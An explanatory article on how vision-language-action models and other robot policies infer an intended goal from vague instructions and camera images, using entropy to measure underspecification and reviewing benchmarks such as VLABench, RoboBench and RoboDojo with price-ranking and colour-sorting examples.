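# How Robots Infer a Goal from a Vague Instruction and What They See

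## How robots take instructions from words and pictures

Robots that follow everyday language work from the words a person speaks or types and the pictures from the robot's cameras. Suppose a table holds four goods with price labels (a tin of tomatoes, a jar of honey, a bar of soap and a packet of tea) and someone asks the robot arm beside it to "line these up from cheapest to dearest". The request names no object, position or price. A shop assistant would read the labels, choose an order and arrange the goods, most likely from left to right. To do the same, the robot's software must use the words and pictures to work out one particular row, and then how to move the gripper to produce it.

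The row is the *goal*, the final arrangement of objects that the person wants. Ranking four prices is a small calculation, but some part of the robot system has to do it, and current systems differ considerably in which part does.

### What goes into a policy and what comes out

Roboticists call the program that turns an instruction and sensor readings into movements a *policy*. Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PARC*, a paper on adding reasoning to robot models, write a policy in a form that comes down to

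π(a | h, g)

which reads: the probability of the movements *a*, given the history *h* and the instruction *g*. The letter *g* is easy to misread. It stands for the text of the instruction, "line these up from cheapest to dearest", and not for the goal. The formula has no symbol for the goal at all. A policy may work out the intended row explicitly on the way to a movement, or it may not.

The history *h* is the record of what the sensors registered and what the arm did, in order, since the episode began. Each observation consists of one or more camera images and usually a reading of the robot's own joints. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) note that most models of the kind they review use only the current images, partly because long histories are slow to process and partly because a model can learn to rely on cues in them that are irrelevant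 to the right movement. For the goods on the table, ignoring the history often does no harm, since a half-finished row shows what the arm has already done. It would matter if the gripper set the honey down with its label facing away from every camera.

The output *a* is a short run of movements called an *action chunk*. Each movement is a target for the joints or the gripper. The first version of GR00T N1, NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, outputs 16 movements at a time, and a later release outputs 40. Chunks are needed because a large model can run only a few times a second, while a robot needs commands tens of times a second. Often the robot carries out only the first part of a chunk before the policy runs again on fresh images. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) explains this for its own type of model. Lining up four goods therefore takes many runs of the policy with the same *g*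 and a changing *h*. No single output contains the whole plan, and each run has to follow the same order of goods.

The formula gives a probability for each possible movement rather than choosing one, because several movements can be equally right. For example, the arm may begin with the soap or the tea. A policy that averaged those two movements would send the gripper to the empty space between the objects.

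### How a vision-language-action model is made

A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes in images and text and answers in text. Its training data come largely from the web and include many examples of price tags, bars of soap and the word "cheapest", so a user can show it a photograph of the table and ask which item costs least. But it cannot move a robot's arm. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a policy that developers make by training a VLM further on robot data until it outputs movements. The name dates from 2023 and the model RT-2, which output its movements as text.

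The robot data consist of *demonstrations*, in which a person performs a task through the robot, usually by remote control, while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and movements. A text label describes the task. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for 18 tasks on real two-armed robots. Operators guided a "leader" arm, and a "follower" arm of the same make carried out the motion. Four operators supplied 100 demonstrations for each task, recorded 25 times a second with one camera at the head and one on each wrist, and people then checked every recording. This produced just under 18 hours of data. Commercial developers work at a much larger scale. π0, an early VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, learned from about 10,000 hours of data.

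Training on demonstrations goes by the name of *imitation learning*. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, the paper on a successor to π0, give the usual objective. In the notation above, training adjusts the model so as to make

the average of log π(a | h, g) over all demonstrations

as large as possible. Put plainly, the model should give a high probability to the movement that the person in fact made, in view of the images and the label. The logarithm punishes a model heavily for treating the demonstrated movement as nearly impossible.

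The objective concerns only movements. A recording of someone ranking goods by price shows that the gripper went to the soap first, but not that it did so because the soap cost least. Puthumanaillam and colleagues point out that demonstrations record what the robot did and typically omit the reasons, so they add the reasons as text, which they call reasoning traces. Without something like these traces, the robot has to get the connection between price and order from the underlying VLM or learn it from enough varied demonstrations.

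It is therefore important to preserve the VLM's knowledge when converting it into a policy, but that knowledge does not always survive intact. Many VLAs attach to the VLM a smaller network, the *action expert*, which starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps into a smooth movement. In π0.7, the VLM has about 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and the action expert has 860 million. Kadam and Parsa report that attaching an untrained action expert can damage what the VLM has learned about meaning. One defence, used in π0.7, is to let the action expert receive the VLM's internal signals but stop the expert's errors from changing the VLM. The VLM learns about movement separately, by predicting a coded version of it. Another common defence is to keep mixing questions about web images into the robot training.

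Developers often train a robot's policy in stages. The first stage covers many robots and tasks, and a later stage, *fine-tuning*, continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for one robot or one kind of work. π0.5 was meant for housework by robots on wheels, yet 97.6% of the examples in its first stage came from other robots, laboratory tasks and the web. Only about 400 hours of data came from mobile robots in real homes. Several projects in Kadam and Parsa's survey fine-tuned a policy for a new task with only about 50 demonstrations.

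### World action models

A *world action model* (WAM) chooses the robot's movements, as a VLA does, and also predicts the camera images they will lead to, such as how the table will look as the arm moves. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes WAMs, which are policies and so choose actions, from plain *world models*, which only predict what will follow from a given action.

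Designs differ in how they connect the pictures to the movements. In the most direct design, a video model first generates images of the task going well, and a second model works out which movements would get the robot from the present image to the generated ones. If the generated video shows the honey in the wrong place, the robot will put it there. Other designs skip the finished video and pass on only the video model's internal features, which is faster but leaves a person nothing to inspect. Others generate images and movements together in one network. The category is loosely defined, and *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026) includes models that predict video only during training and produce only movements when they run.

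A VLA is built on a model of images and text (a VLM), while most current WAMs are built on a model that generates video. Kadam and Parsa, following the developers of one WAM, argue that the VLM brings knowledge of language and the meaning of objects but has learned about physics only from robot movements, whereas the video model has learned how scenes change but not how to follow or reason about language. If so, the VLM should be the better starting point for a request like the one about prices, where the motions are easy and the words and labels are difficult, though this is inferred from the design and is not a finding. The two families are also converging. Some WAMs now include a reasoning module, and π0.7, a VLA, can take generated pictures of the near future as part of its input.

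### Three ways to connect language to the arm

A single VLA can do the whole job *from end to end*. Images and instruction enter one network, movements come out, and nothing in between has to state which item is cheapest. Black and colleagues modify this design in π0.5 by having the network write a short text before it moves, for example "pick up the plate". With *s* for that text, their decomposition becomes

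π(a, s | h, g) = π(a | h, s) · π(s | h, g)

The robot uses the last factor to choose the next step from the scene and the instruction, and the factor before it to choose movements from the scene and that step. The instruction *g* does not appear in the movement factor, so once the step *s* is written, the person's own words have no further influence on that chunk of movement. If *s* is "pick up the honey" when the soap should go first, the robot makes a mistake even if it grasps the honey perfectly.

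In π0.5 one network computes both factors, whereas a *VLM with a separate controller* divides them between two models. The VLM produces a line of text from the scene and the instruction, and a separately trained policy carries it out. This lets a person read what the robot is about to do, and it keeps slow reasoning out of the fast control loop. A person can also take the VLM's place. Ai and colleagues coached π0.7 aloud, step by step, through unfamiliar jobs such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, then used the record of the coaching to train a model that issues the steps itself. The weakness of this design is that the controller has to have learned what the text means. A correct ranking of prices doesn't help if the controller responds badly to "put the tea to the right of the soap".

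In the newest approach, the robot is controlled by a *general-purpose model*, a frontier language model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 that was not built specially for robots. This approach descends from SayCan (2022), in which a language model picked the robot's next step from a list of ready-made skills, and Code as Policies (2023), in which a language model wrote the robot's control program. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model picking from a list can do only what the listed skills allow, and that a model that writes a program beforehand cannot change its approach if something unexpected happens while the program runs. The paper studies a version in which the model keeps working throughout the task and commands the arm directly.

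Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe one cycle of such direct control in *Make Code as Policy Great Again*. The model inspects the camera images, then chooses the gripper's position and angle and whether it should be open or closed. Ordinary control software works out the joint angles and carries out the motion. The model then inspects the result and decides again. The general-purpose model is itself the policy here, and *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) presents this as an alternative to policies trained specifically to produce movements. Direct control is slow because the robot waits while the model reasons about every movement. Ge and colleagues therefore have one model write small programs, each covering a complete motion such as picking up an object and placing it, and have another model choose among them after looking at the scene again. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and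 Gemini 4 Hydrogen also control arms through code, which they write and run themselves.

### Scoring the result

The usual measure of a policy is its *success rate*, the share of trials in which the final arrangement meets all the test's conditions. Each trial either succeeds or fails, so a row with the soap and tea in the right places but the other two goods swapped counts as a failure, just like a row the robot never began. Some tests, including RoboDojo, therefore add a score for partial progress.

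Comparisons between success rates use *percentage points*, the difference between two percentages. A policy that improves from 40% to 50% has gained 10 percentage points, although it succeeds 25% more often. A difference is less reliable when it comes from fewer trials. RoboDojo tests each policy 50 times on each simulated task and 10 times on each real-robot task, so one lucky grasp raises the success rate for a task by 2 percentage points in simulation and by 10 on real robots.

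Simulated trials run in physics software, which can handle many scenes at once and repeat any of them exactly. They are good for finding which kinds of task a policy fails at, but they only partly reproduce contact between objects, camera noise and inaccurate motors. Hardware trials include all of these, but they are slow and expensive, and small changes in lighting or in the position of a jar can spoil a comparison. Chen and colleagues keep object positions consistent by overlaying a picture of the intended starting layout on the live camera view, so that a person can put every object back in place before the next trial. Three people then score each recorded trial without knowing which policy produced it.

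In simulation, a program usually judges whether the robot has succeeded, using conditions its programmer wrote. Bagherieh and colleagues point out that the instructions in LIBERO, a widely used simulated test, do not specify which side of a stove counts as its front or how far a drawer must open, though the checking program applies a fixed rule for both. Anyone writing a test for "line these up from cheapest to dearest" would likewise have to decide whether a right-to-left row is correct.

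## What an instruction can leave unsaid

An instruction can be incomplete on its own but specify a single goal when combined with the scene. Suppose someone asks for "the cup that matches the saucer." To a person in the next room who knows only that the table holds three cups, the request fits three goals equally well. Seeing the table narrows these to one, because only one cup has the saucer's blue rim.

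### Measuring the gap

Entropy puts a number on this. Call the goal *Z*, a hidden variable because neither the words nor the pictures display it. As before, *g* is the instruction, and *o* is the scene as the robot observes it. Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about *Z*, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

H(Z | g) = −Σ p(z | g) · log₂ p(z | g)

The sum runs over every possible goal *z*. For *n* equally likely goals, the entropy is log₂ n bits, so the person in the next room has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty. After the person looks, one goal has probability 1, so the entropy, H(Z | g, o), is 0.

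An instruction is *underspecified* if H(Z | g) is above zero. A task is an *implicit-goal task* if its instruction is underspecified and H(Z | g, o) is near zero. The difference between the two entropies is the information that the robot has to get from the scene. The second entropy only has to be near zero because some doubt nearly always remains. If the blue-rimmed cup is right with probability 0.98 and each of the other two with probability 0.01, the entropy is 0.16 bits, and few people would stop to ask which cup was meant.

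The probabilities are those that a person with ordinary knowledge would assign, not the robot's, so low entropy means that the task has a clear answer, but the robot may still not find it. *VLABench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a simulated test for robot arms, includes a request to put "the national flower of the Netherlands" into a vase. Anyone who knows that this is the tulip has no doubt about the goal after seeing the flowers. A policy that lacks this fact may assign similar probabilities to several flowers, or a high probability to the wrong one, such as the rose.

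Two arrangements count as the same goal if the person would be equally happy with either. Otherwise, each slightly different position of the cup would be a separate goal and add to the entropy.

What the robot sees can also be more than a single image. In a *VLABench* task, the person says "I'm a bit hungry, could you get me something to eat?" while the only snack is in a closed drawer, so the robot has to open drawers before the goal becomes clear. *WatchAct* (2026) pairs each instruction with a video of a person acting in the scene, and treats the relevant objects, the order of actions and the person's intent as hidden variables to be inferred from the words and the video together. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses scene entropy for the reverse case, measuring how uncertain the task remains to someone who sees the scene but not the instruction.

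### Five kinds of omission

People often describe an object by its use instead of its name, as in "get me something to drink from". If the robot sees one mug among plates and forks, it can infer that the person wants the mug. *VLABench* has many such *unnamed targets*, including "the fruit with the most vitamin C" when the choice is an orange, a banana or an apple. *RoboIRGBench* (2026) turns ordinary robot instructions into indirect references while keeping the task the same. The choice is harder when a mug is beside a measuring jug, because a person could drink from either. The robot can then identify the mug only if it knows which one people prefer.

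A *conditional rule* states two goals, and which one applies depends on the scene, as in "if the mug is dirty, put it in the sink, otherwise put it on the shelf". The condition can be hard to judge because a tea stain may be inside the mug, out of view of any camera, and people differ on whether a mug that held only water is dirty. Guo and colleagues test short instructions of this form, along with negations ("not A") and sequences ("first A, then B"). They give a separate score for choosing the right object or branch, which counts a correct choice even if the policy then fumbles the movement. π0.5 scored 84.1% on this choice when the scenes resembled its training data, and 34.0% when the experimenters changed the scene but kept the wording. Both figures cover all three forms, not conditionals alone.

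An *ordering rule* leaves more open. Before anyone reads the labels, four goods can be arranged in a row in 24 ways, or 4.58 bits. *VLABench* asks the robot to arrange books by year of publication, with the earliest on the far left. The instruction gives the direction, but the robot must know the years from the titles. Two books from the same year would allow two correct rows, and it is unclear which year counts for a recent reprint of an old novel. Another task asks the robot to put snooker balls into the pockets in order of their score. Every order ends with the same balls in the pockets, so the final arrangement doesn't fully describe what the person wants, and *Z* must also include the sequence.

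Sometimes the person names the object and the destination but not a step that has to come first, an *unstated preliminary step*. In *VLABench*, the robot has to make juice with an unplugged juicer, or hang *The Starry Night* "steadily" when the nail is loose. The missing step is mainly part of the plan. It is part of the goal only to the extent that the person also wants its result, such as a tight nail. In another *VLABench* task, the person wants a cold drink, but the fridge turns out not to contain it and a warm one is on the table. The expected solution is to chill the warm drink first, although a thirsty person might prefer to drink it warm right away.

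An *exclusion* states what to leave alone, as in "clear away everything but the breakables". With five objects on the table, each can stay or go, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible goals, or 5 bits if all are equally likely. The robot has to judge whether each object is breakable, and one mistake fails the trial. A plastic wine glass is hard to judge because it looks breakable but isn't. In one *VLABench* task, the person doesn't state the exclusion. They ask the robot to store leftover food "properly", and the robot should put ingredients and fruit in the fridge but not snacks, though many people would keep bananas out too.

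### When looking does not help

If two of the three cups have a blue rim, one bit of uncertainty remains however carefully the robot looks. This is *real ambiguity*, where more than one goal still fits what the robot sees. If no cup has a blue rim, the instruction is *defective*, because no action can satisfy it. Entropy is no use here, since there is no correct goal to assign probability to. The instruction can be the same in all three cases, so nobody can tell from the wording alone which one the robot is in.

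An instruction can leave out the criterion the person has in mind. *VLABench* includes the instruction "Cluster the toys into two classes" for figures of Spider-Man, Hawkeye, Nami and Chopper. Four objects can form two groups in seven ways, so identifying the intended grouping takes 2.81 bits of information if all seven are equally likely. The common-sense division is by franchise, with Spider-Man and Hawkeye from Marvel in one group and Nami and Chopper from *One Piece* in the other. But Chopper is a reindeer, and a child might well separate the animal from the people. For a similar task with books, the prompt that generated the instructions forbade any mention of how to classify them. This makes the request sound natural but may leave several sensible answers.

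### Writing an instruction from its answer

Zhang and colleagues built *VLABench* partly because earlier tests relied on template instructions, which are set phrases with a slot for the object. *VLABench* has 100 categories of task and more than 2,000 objects. They also count the "reasoning steps" in a task, meaning any inference from common sense, logic or the meaning of the words. By their count, tasks in four older tests, including LIBERO, require no reasoning steps, while those in *VLABench* require 1.78 on average.

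The language model GPT-4o generated the instructions from prompts that listed the objects in each scene and identified the target. For each case, it had to write ten different instructions that all referred to that target. For the common-sense version, it had to find a characteristic that sets the target apart from the other objects. For a conversational version, labeled "semantic" in the test, it had to write an everyday remark that implies a need for the target without naming it.

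The robot has to reason in the opposite direction, and Bayes' rule relates the two:

p(z | g, o) ∝ p(g | z, o) · p(z | o)

The factor p(g | z, o) is the probability that someone who wants *z* would use these words. An instruction written to describe the target makes this probability high for the target, but the goal is clear only if the probability is also low for every other object on the table. "The toy from the Marvel series" works when the choice is Hulk, Batman or Mickey Mouse. If Iron Man is also on the table, the instruction fits him and Hulk equally well, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. This is why it matters that the prompt requires a *distinguishing* characteristic.

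GPT-4o's instructions sometimes named the target. The examples in the conversational prompt include a request for "a Luffy figure" when Luffy is the target. *EnactOpt* (2026) reproduces three wordings of a request for one book. The plain wording names the book, a biography of Steve Jobs. The common-sense wording describes it as a biography of a visionary co-founder of a major technology company. The conversational wording mentions a presentation on entrepreneurs, then asks for the Steve Jobs biography by name. Only the common-sense wording is underspecified by the definition above, so the conversational version tests, at least in part, whether a policy can find a stated target in a longer speech.

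For the 2025 results, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five policies on five simple tasks, with 200 demonstrations each, and ran 250 trials for each version. π0 did best with the target named, succeeding in 13.2% of trials. Its success rate fell to 5.2% with the common-sense wording and 3.6% with the conversational one. The evidence for this drop is thin, because nearly all of π0's successes came from one task, pressing a button in front of a painting, where its success rate fell from 54% to 22% and 18%. On three of the other four tasks, it never succeeded under any of these wordings, so those tasks could not show whether wording affected success.

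The test also has an *intention score*, the share of trials in which the gripper came within about 15 centimetres of the target. π0's average score barely changed, at 59.6% with the target named and 60.4% with either of the other wordings. This is weak evidence that π0 understood the requests and failed only in the movement, because the average combines opposite changes. With the common-sense wording, the score fell from 66% to 44% on the paintings and rose from 10% to 40% on the toys. A gripper can also pass within 15 centimetres of the right toy on its way to the wrong one.

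Later scores are much higher. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *UNITAS*, a paper on a world action model of that name, report these success rates, in per cent:

| Policy | Target named | Common-sense wording | Conversational wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 47.0 | 29.1 | 17.3 |
| π0-FAST | 56.2 | 38.0 | 35.0 |
| X-VLA | 40.0 | 33.0 | 39.0 |
| π0.5 | 65.4 | 43.9 | 48.2 |
| UNITAS | 75.1 | 53.8 | 67.7 |

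π0 appears in both sets of results, at 13.2% and 47.0% with the target named, so the rise cannot come from a better model alone. The test's use has changed. *When to Switch* (2026) describes a version with ten tasks and 500 demonstrations for each. Comparisons within the table are safer than comparisons across the two years.

In the table, the common-sense wording lowers every policy's score, by amounts ranging from 7 percentage points for X-VLA to more than 21 for π0.5 and UNITAS. The policy with the highest scores has almost the largest loss, so better handling of the named target has not removed the difficulty. The conversational wording lowers scores less than the common-sense wording for X-VLA, π0.5 and UNITAS, as one would expect if it often names the target. It lowers them more for π0 and π0-FAST, perhaps because they handle the extra sentences poorly. Wang and colleagues also report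 lower intention scores for all five policies with the common-sense wording. The intention score for π0.5 fell from 80.4% to 60.0%, so part of its loss of more than 21 points probably came from choosing the wrong object rather than from difficulty handling it.

### The same task asked for in two ways

*RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tests planning without a robot. A VLM is given a picture and an instruction and writes a list of steps, such as picking up a cup and placing it on a table. Each task comes in two forms with the same picture and reference plan. The explicit form states the action and the object. A language model rewrote this as a need to produce the second form. It was told to use a unique feature of the target, sound like everyday speech and never name the object or the task. One example for watering a plant reads "This plant's leaves look a bit droopy today", followed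 by a plea to bring it back to life.

Another model grades the plan. It counts how many of the reference steps the plan contains, then goes through the plan in order and counts how many of the necessary changes, such as an open drawer, the plan would produce. The two counts combine into a score out of 100. In the 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51.2 on explicit instructions and 19.6 on implicit ones. GPT-4o scored 45.6 and 19.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 47.8 and 14.5, and people scored 59.9 and 61.1.

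Luo and colleagues also ran GPT-4o without the pictures, and it scored 38.8 on explicit instructions and 11.1 on implicit ones. Including the pictures raised the score by 6.8 points when the instruction named everything and by 7.9 points when it didn't. An implicit instruction leaves out information that the model is supposed to get from the scene, so the pictures should have helped far more there. This result fits Luo and colleagues' explanation that the models failed to use the scene when interpreting the request.

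The human scores suggest that the implicit instructions were clear enough, but the comparison is uneven. According to an updated version of the paper, annotators saw the picture and the instruction along with a candidate plan, which they had to judge. Judging a plan is easier than writing one, and the plan may reveal the goal.

The updated version covers newer models and adds an experiment on 100 of the implicit cases. Luo and colleagues told GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to infer the person's intent, then the relevant objects, then the desired final state, before answering. On the 61 planning cases, the scores changed by +1.6, 0.0 and −3.1 points, and most individual scores did not change. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models' weakness is in connecting intent to the scene and that prompting cannot fix it. With so few cases, the result rules out a large benefit from this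 prompt but not a small one, and the experiment did not test training a model to reason this way.

### Whether there is one correct goal

At home, the person who asked for "something to drink from" can say whether the robot brought the right thing. When GPT-4o writes the instruction, there is no such person to ask, so the builders decide which target counts as correct. The only check on their choice is whether other people would have understood the words the same way.

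When people would not all give the same answer, the share giving each answer can serve as its probability in the entropy formula. If nine people in ten would build the price row from left to right and one from right to left, the entropy is 0.47 bits. An even split gives one bit. Entropy does not distinguish between people who are all unsure and people who are each certain of a different answer. For example, two people may have firm and opposite views on whether a plastic wine glass belongs with the breakables. The instruction is then unambiguous to a robot that knows which of them is speaking, but it remains ambiguous in a benchmark that does not identify the speaker.

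Luo and colleagues handle disagreement mostly by removing it. At least one more person rechecks every item, items can go to adjudication for reasons that include having more than one plausible goal, and the team corrects or drops items with ambiguous language. In a sample kept for validation, less than 4% disagreement remained after adjudication, but this figure doesn't show how often people disagreed at first. The team also had model judges rate 50 implicit instructions on whether the intended goal could be recovered. A judge with access to the picture gave every instruction 5 out of 5, and a judge that worked from text alone gave an average of 4.92. These ratings are weak evidence, because a judge has to know the intended goal to rate it, and almost any goal looks recoverable to someone who already knows it. If the text-only judge had only the wording to go on, its score would also suggest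 that many of the instructions are clear with little help from the scene.

*VLABench* fixes the answer in advance by giving each task a target and a program that checks conditions such as whether one object is inside another. When scoring written plans, both projects allow different routes to the same goal. A plan for juice may add the apples before or after the oranges, provided the juicer is open first. Neither method gives credit for a different goal that some people would have preferred. A scorer could instead accept any arrangement chosen by, for example, a fifth of the annotators. That would keep the plastic wine glass in the test, but it would also pass a robot that guessed one of those arrangements.

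## What sorting by a rule and ranking by price require

"Put each block in the bowl of its colour" and "line these up from cheapest to most expensive" are both rules that the robot has to apply to the objects in front of it, but only in the second does an object's place depend on the other objects. The robot can put a red block in the red bowl whatever colour the other blocks are. To place a jar of honey in the price order, it has to know what everything else costs.

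Both tasks break down into steps, such as reading a label or comparing two prices. An end-to-end policy may not perform these steps separately or in a fixed order, but it still needs the same information to get the arrangement right, so the steps help identify what can go wrong.

### Matching by colour

Suppose the table holds six blocks and three bowls. The robot has to find them, read their colours, match each block to a bowl, keep track of which blocks it has moved, and stop after the last one. There are 3⁶ = 729 ways to distribute the blocks among the bowls, so a robot that ignored the colours would almost never sort them correctly.

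Finding the objects gets harder on a crowded table. In RoboDojo, Chen and colleagues ran 12 simulated tasks both in a standard scene and in scenes with new lighting, new backgrounds, new objects and up to 25 pieces of clutter. π0.5's average score for partial progress fell from 20.9 out of 100 in the standard scene to 5.8 in the altered ones. The altered scenes combined all these changes, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop was due to clutter alone.

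Pairing is sometimes one-to-one. In a RoboDojo task called `fasten_screws`, the robot must insert three screws into nuts of the same colour and tighten them. The three colours come from a set of five and vary between trials. Because each nut takes one screw, there are only six possible pairings, and a robot could notice some of its mistakes. If it reads two screws as red but sees only one red nut, it must have misread something. It couldn't detect a misread block this way when sorting blocks into bowls, because a bowl can hold any number of them.

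Other instructions don't name a container. *TOPReward* (2026), a paper on measuring a robot's progress, includes "Put the cubes of the same colors together" among its 130 real-robot tasks. The robot has to decide where each group goes. RoboDojo's `classify_objects` task leaves a similar choice. The robot sorts three categories of object into three baskets, and it can use any basket for any category as long as each category gets its own basket. All 3! = 6 possible arrangements count as the same goal.

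This freedom gives the robot more to remember. Once it has put one piece of fruit in the left basket, all the fruit has to go there. A policy that uses only the current images must work out that choice from what is visible in the basket each time it runs. The robot has less to remember with coloured bowls, because any block still on the table needs moving and its bowl never changes.

Even when each placement is fairly reliable, the errors add up. In *World-Calibrated Proposal-to-Action Flow for Vision-Language-Action Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested colour sorting on a real robot. In 25 trials, π0.5 put the red block in the bin 23 times, went on to place the blue block 18 times, and finished with the yellow block 16 times. It therefore completed 64% of the trials, although its first placement succeeded in 92%. If each placement independently succeeded 92% of the time, all three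 would work in 78% of trials. The observed rate was lower, but 25 trials are too few to show that the later blocks were harder.

A test can easily leave out the last step, stopping. *IntentVLA* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced AliasBench, a simulated test that ends each trial as soon as the robot succeeds, so a robot that would have gone on to take the last block out of its bowl would still pass. Several RoboDojo instructions end with a command to reset the arm, which makes finishing part of the task.

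To stop at the right moment, some part of the system has to judge whether the job is done. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests models that make this kind of judgement, called "value models", which score how well a robot is carrying out an instruction but don't control it. The test covers 15 simulated tasks adapted from RoboDojo and 20 tasks on real robots. In some cases the recording stays the same and only the instruction changes, so the score should change too. In others, the robot does the same job in different valid orders, just as someone might start with either the red blocks or the blue ones.

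Liu and colleagues found that even models that understood the instruction and the robot's progress well had trouble recognising when the robot had corrected a mistake. The models also scored equally valid ways of doing the job inconsistently. A robot that relied on such a model might keep adjusting an arrangement that was already right. This is a guess, because the main comparison covers the models' judgements rather than their effect on a robot's behaviour.

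### Ranking by discounted price

For the price task, suppose that three of the four goods have a discount:

| Item | List price | Discount | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20.00 | 50% | $10.00 |
| B | $12.00 | 10% | $10.80 |
| C | $15.00 | 40% | $9.00 |
| D | $9.50 | none | $9.50 |

The calculation for each item is

final price = list price × (1 − discount)

and an item's place in the row is one more than the number of items with a lower final price. From cheapest to dearest, the row is C, D, A, B.

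To rank the items by price, the robot has to read the tags, match each discount to the right item, do three multiplications and sort the results. It needs a *total order*, which means that for any two items one comes first, and that these decisions are consistent, so if C comes before D and D comes before A, then C comes before A. Sorting four items can take up to five comparisons, which is consistent with the 4.58 bits of uncertainty in their order, since each comparison supplies at most one bit.

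With these prices, a robot that ignored the discounts and sorted by list price would build the row D, B, C, A, with every item in the wrong place. It would make the same mistake every time, so it would do worse than a random order, which would be right 1 time in 24, or 1 time in 12 if the test accepted a row in either direction. If all four items had the same percentage discount, the robot would pass without reading any of the discounts.

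In this example, a robot that put the largest discount first would build the row A, C, B, D, and so would a robot that ranked the list prices from highest to lowest. A tester who saw only the finished row couldn't tell which mistake the robot had made, and would need to change the prices to find out.

Partial credit depends on what the tester counts. The list-price row has none of its four items in the right place, which is worse than the average of one for a random row. But it has three of the six pairs in the right order, which is the average for a random row.

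Reading the tags is a large source of risk in its own right. There are seven numbers to read, four prices and three discounts. If the robot reads each correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all seven right in

0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

or about 70% of trials. Noticing that D has no discount is arguably an eighth reading, which would lower the figure to 66%. To read all seven correctly in 95% of trials, the robot would need to be right about 99.3% of the time on each.

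If the errors are not independent, the chance of reading all seven numbers correctly could be anywhere from 65% to 95%. For example, a blurred image may cause several tags to be misread at once, so that the errors fall in fewer trials and more trials have none.

Not every misreading changes the row, so the robot may get the order right more often than it gets all the numbers right. If it reads B's discount as 15% instead of 10%, it calculates B's price as $10.20 and still puts B last. But if it reads C's discount as 10% instead of 40%, it calculates C's price as $13.50 and the row becomes D, A, B, C, with all four items in the wrong place. In colour matching, misreading one block puts that block in the wrong bowl but doesn't affect the others.

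The robot then has to move the goods. Four placements that each succeed 95% of the time would reduce the 70% to about 57%.

### From an order to a row on the table

The calculation gives the order of the items but not their positions. If the person and the robot face each other across the table, a row that runs C, D, A, B from the robot's left runs B, A, D, C from the person's left. The robot has to decide whose left to use, where the row begins, and how much space to leave for the items still to come.

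The choice of layout also affects how many moves the robot needs. Suppose the goods start in the order A, B, C, D and must end in the order C, D, A, B. If the row can shift, the robot can move A to the right-hand end and then B, finishing in two moves. If the row must stay in the same four places, with one free spot for setting things down, the robot needs six moves. RoboDojo has a small version of this problem, in which the robot must swap two blocks on three mats, using the empty mat as a temporary place.

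RoboDojo has no task with prices, but two of its tasks involve ranking. In one, the robot lines up five nesting dolls, which have 120 possible orders, from largest to smallest. In the other, `arrange_largest_number`, it places four number tiles in a row to make the largest possible number. With single digits, that means putting the highest digit on the left. This second task is closer to the price task because the robot has to read symbols and work out from the purpose which order the person wants. But it involves no second quantity, such as a discount, and the instruction gives the direction of the ranking.

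Some tasks described as ranking need no comparison. RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated test for two-armed robots, includes "Blocks Ranking RGB", where the order is always red, green, blue. Each colour has its own place, so the task is colour matching with positions in a row instead of bowls. He and colleagues trained policies on tidy scenes and tested them 100 times in randomised ones. π0.5 succeeded in 35% of trials and their own policy in 46%, while eight of the twelve policies scored below 10%. The results come from a selection of ten tasks on which their policy had its largest lead, so the gap between the policies is probably not typical. The low scores are still informative because the task requires no reading or arithmetic.

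*RoboSPA* (2026) tests ranking at five levels of difficulty. One policy ranked blocks by size in 91% of trials at the easiest level and 8% at the hardest. Its success rate at ranking by colour fell from 88% to 11%, but another policy's fell only from 93% to 63%, so such a steep fall isn't inevitable. The first policy's success rate at putting bottles in a dustbin, which needs no ordering, fell only from 95% to 61%. This suggests that ordering makes a task considerably harder, although putting a bottle in a dustbin also takes much less care than placing a block in a row.

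### Ties, hidden tags and conflicting attributes

Ties are more of a problem for the tester than for the robot. If B's discount were 25%, B and C would both cost $9.00, and the row could begin with either. Most people would accept both rows, but a checking program that stored only one would wrongly fail a robot that produced the other. Rounding can also create ties. An item at $13.33 less 25% comes to $9.9975, which ties with A at $10.00 only if the program rounds to the nearest cent.

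If D's price tag faces away from every camera, the robot can put C, A and B in order, but D could go in any of four places. That is 2 bits of uncertainty if all four are equally likely. Studying the same image for longer won't help, so the robot has to pick D up or turn it round, and then remember the price once the tag is out of view again.

An AliasBench task called "Inspect Label and Place Block" tests this kind of memory. The robot inspects a hidden label on a block, then has to put the block on the matching area rather than a decoy. By the time it places the block, the label may no longer be visible. Lian and colleagues checked how well the current image indicates the next move in their 12 tasks. They took images from the uncertain moments and found the five most similar images for each. On average, about half of these came from situations that called for a different next move.

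A policy that used only the current image succeeded in 8.7% of trials across three tasks: the label task and two in which a brief flash marks the target object. Lian and colleagues' policy also receives a compact summary of recent images, which helped it reach 31.3% with the same number of demonstrations.

The summary covered only about half a second. Extending it to 0.8 seconds raised the score on these three tasks to 35.9%, but lowered the average for the whole test from 45.8% to 43.7%. Ranking goods by price takes much longer. RoboDojo's demonstrations of multi-step tasks average about 25 seconds, so a robot that read D's price at the start would need a longer-lasting record of it, such as a written note.

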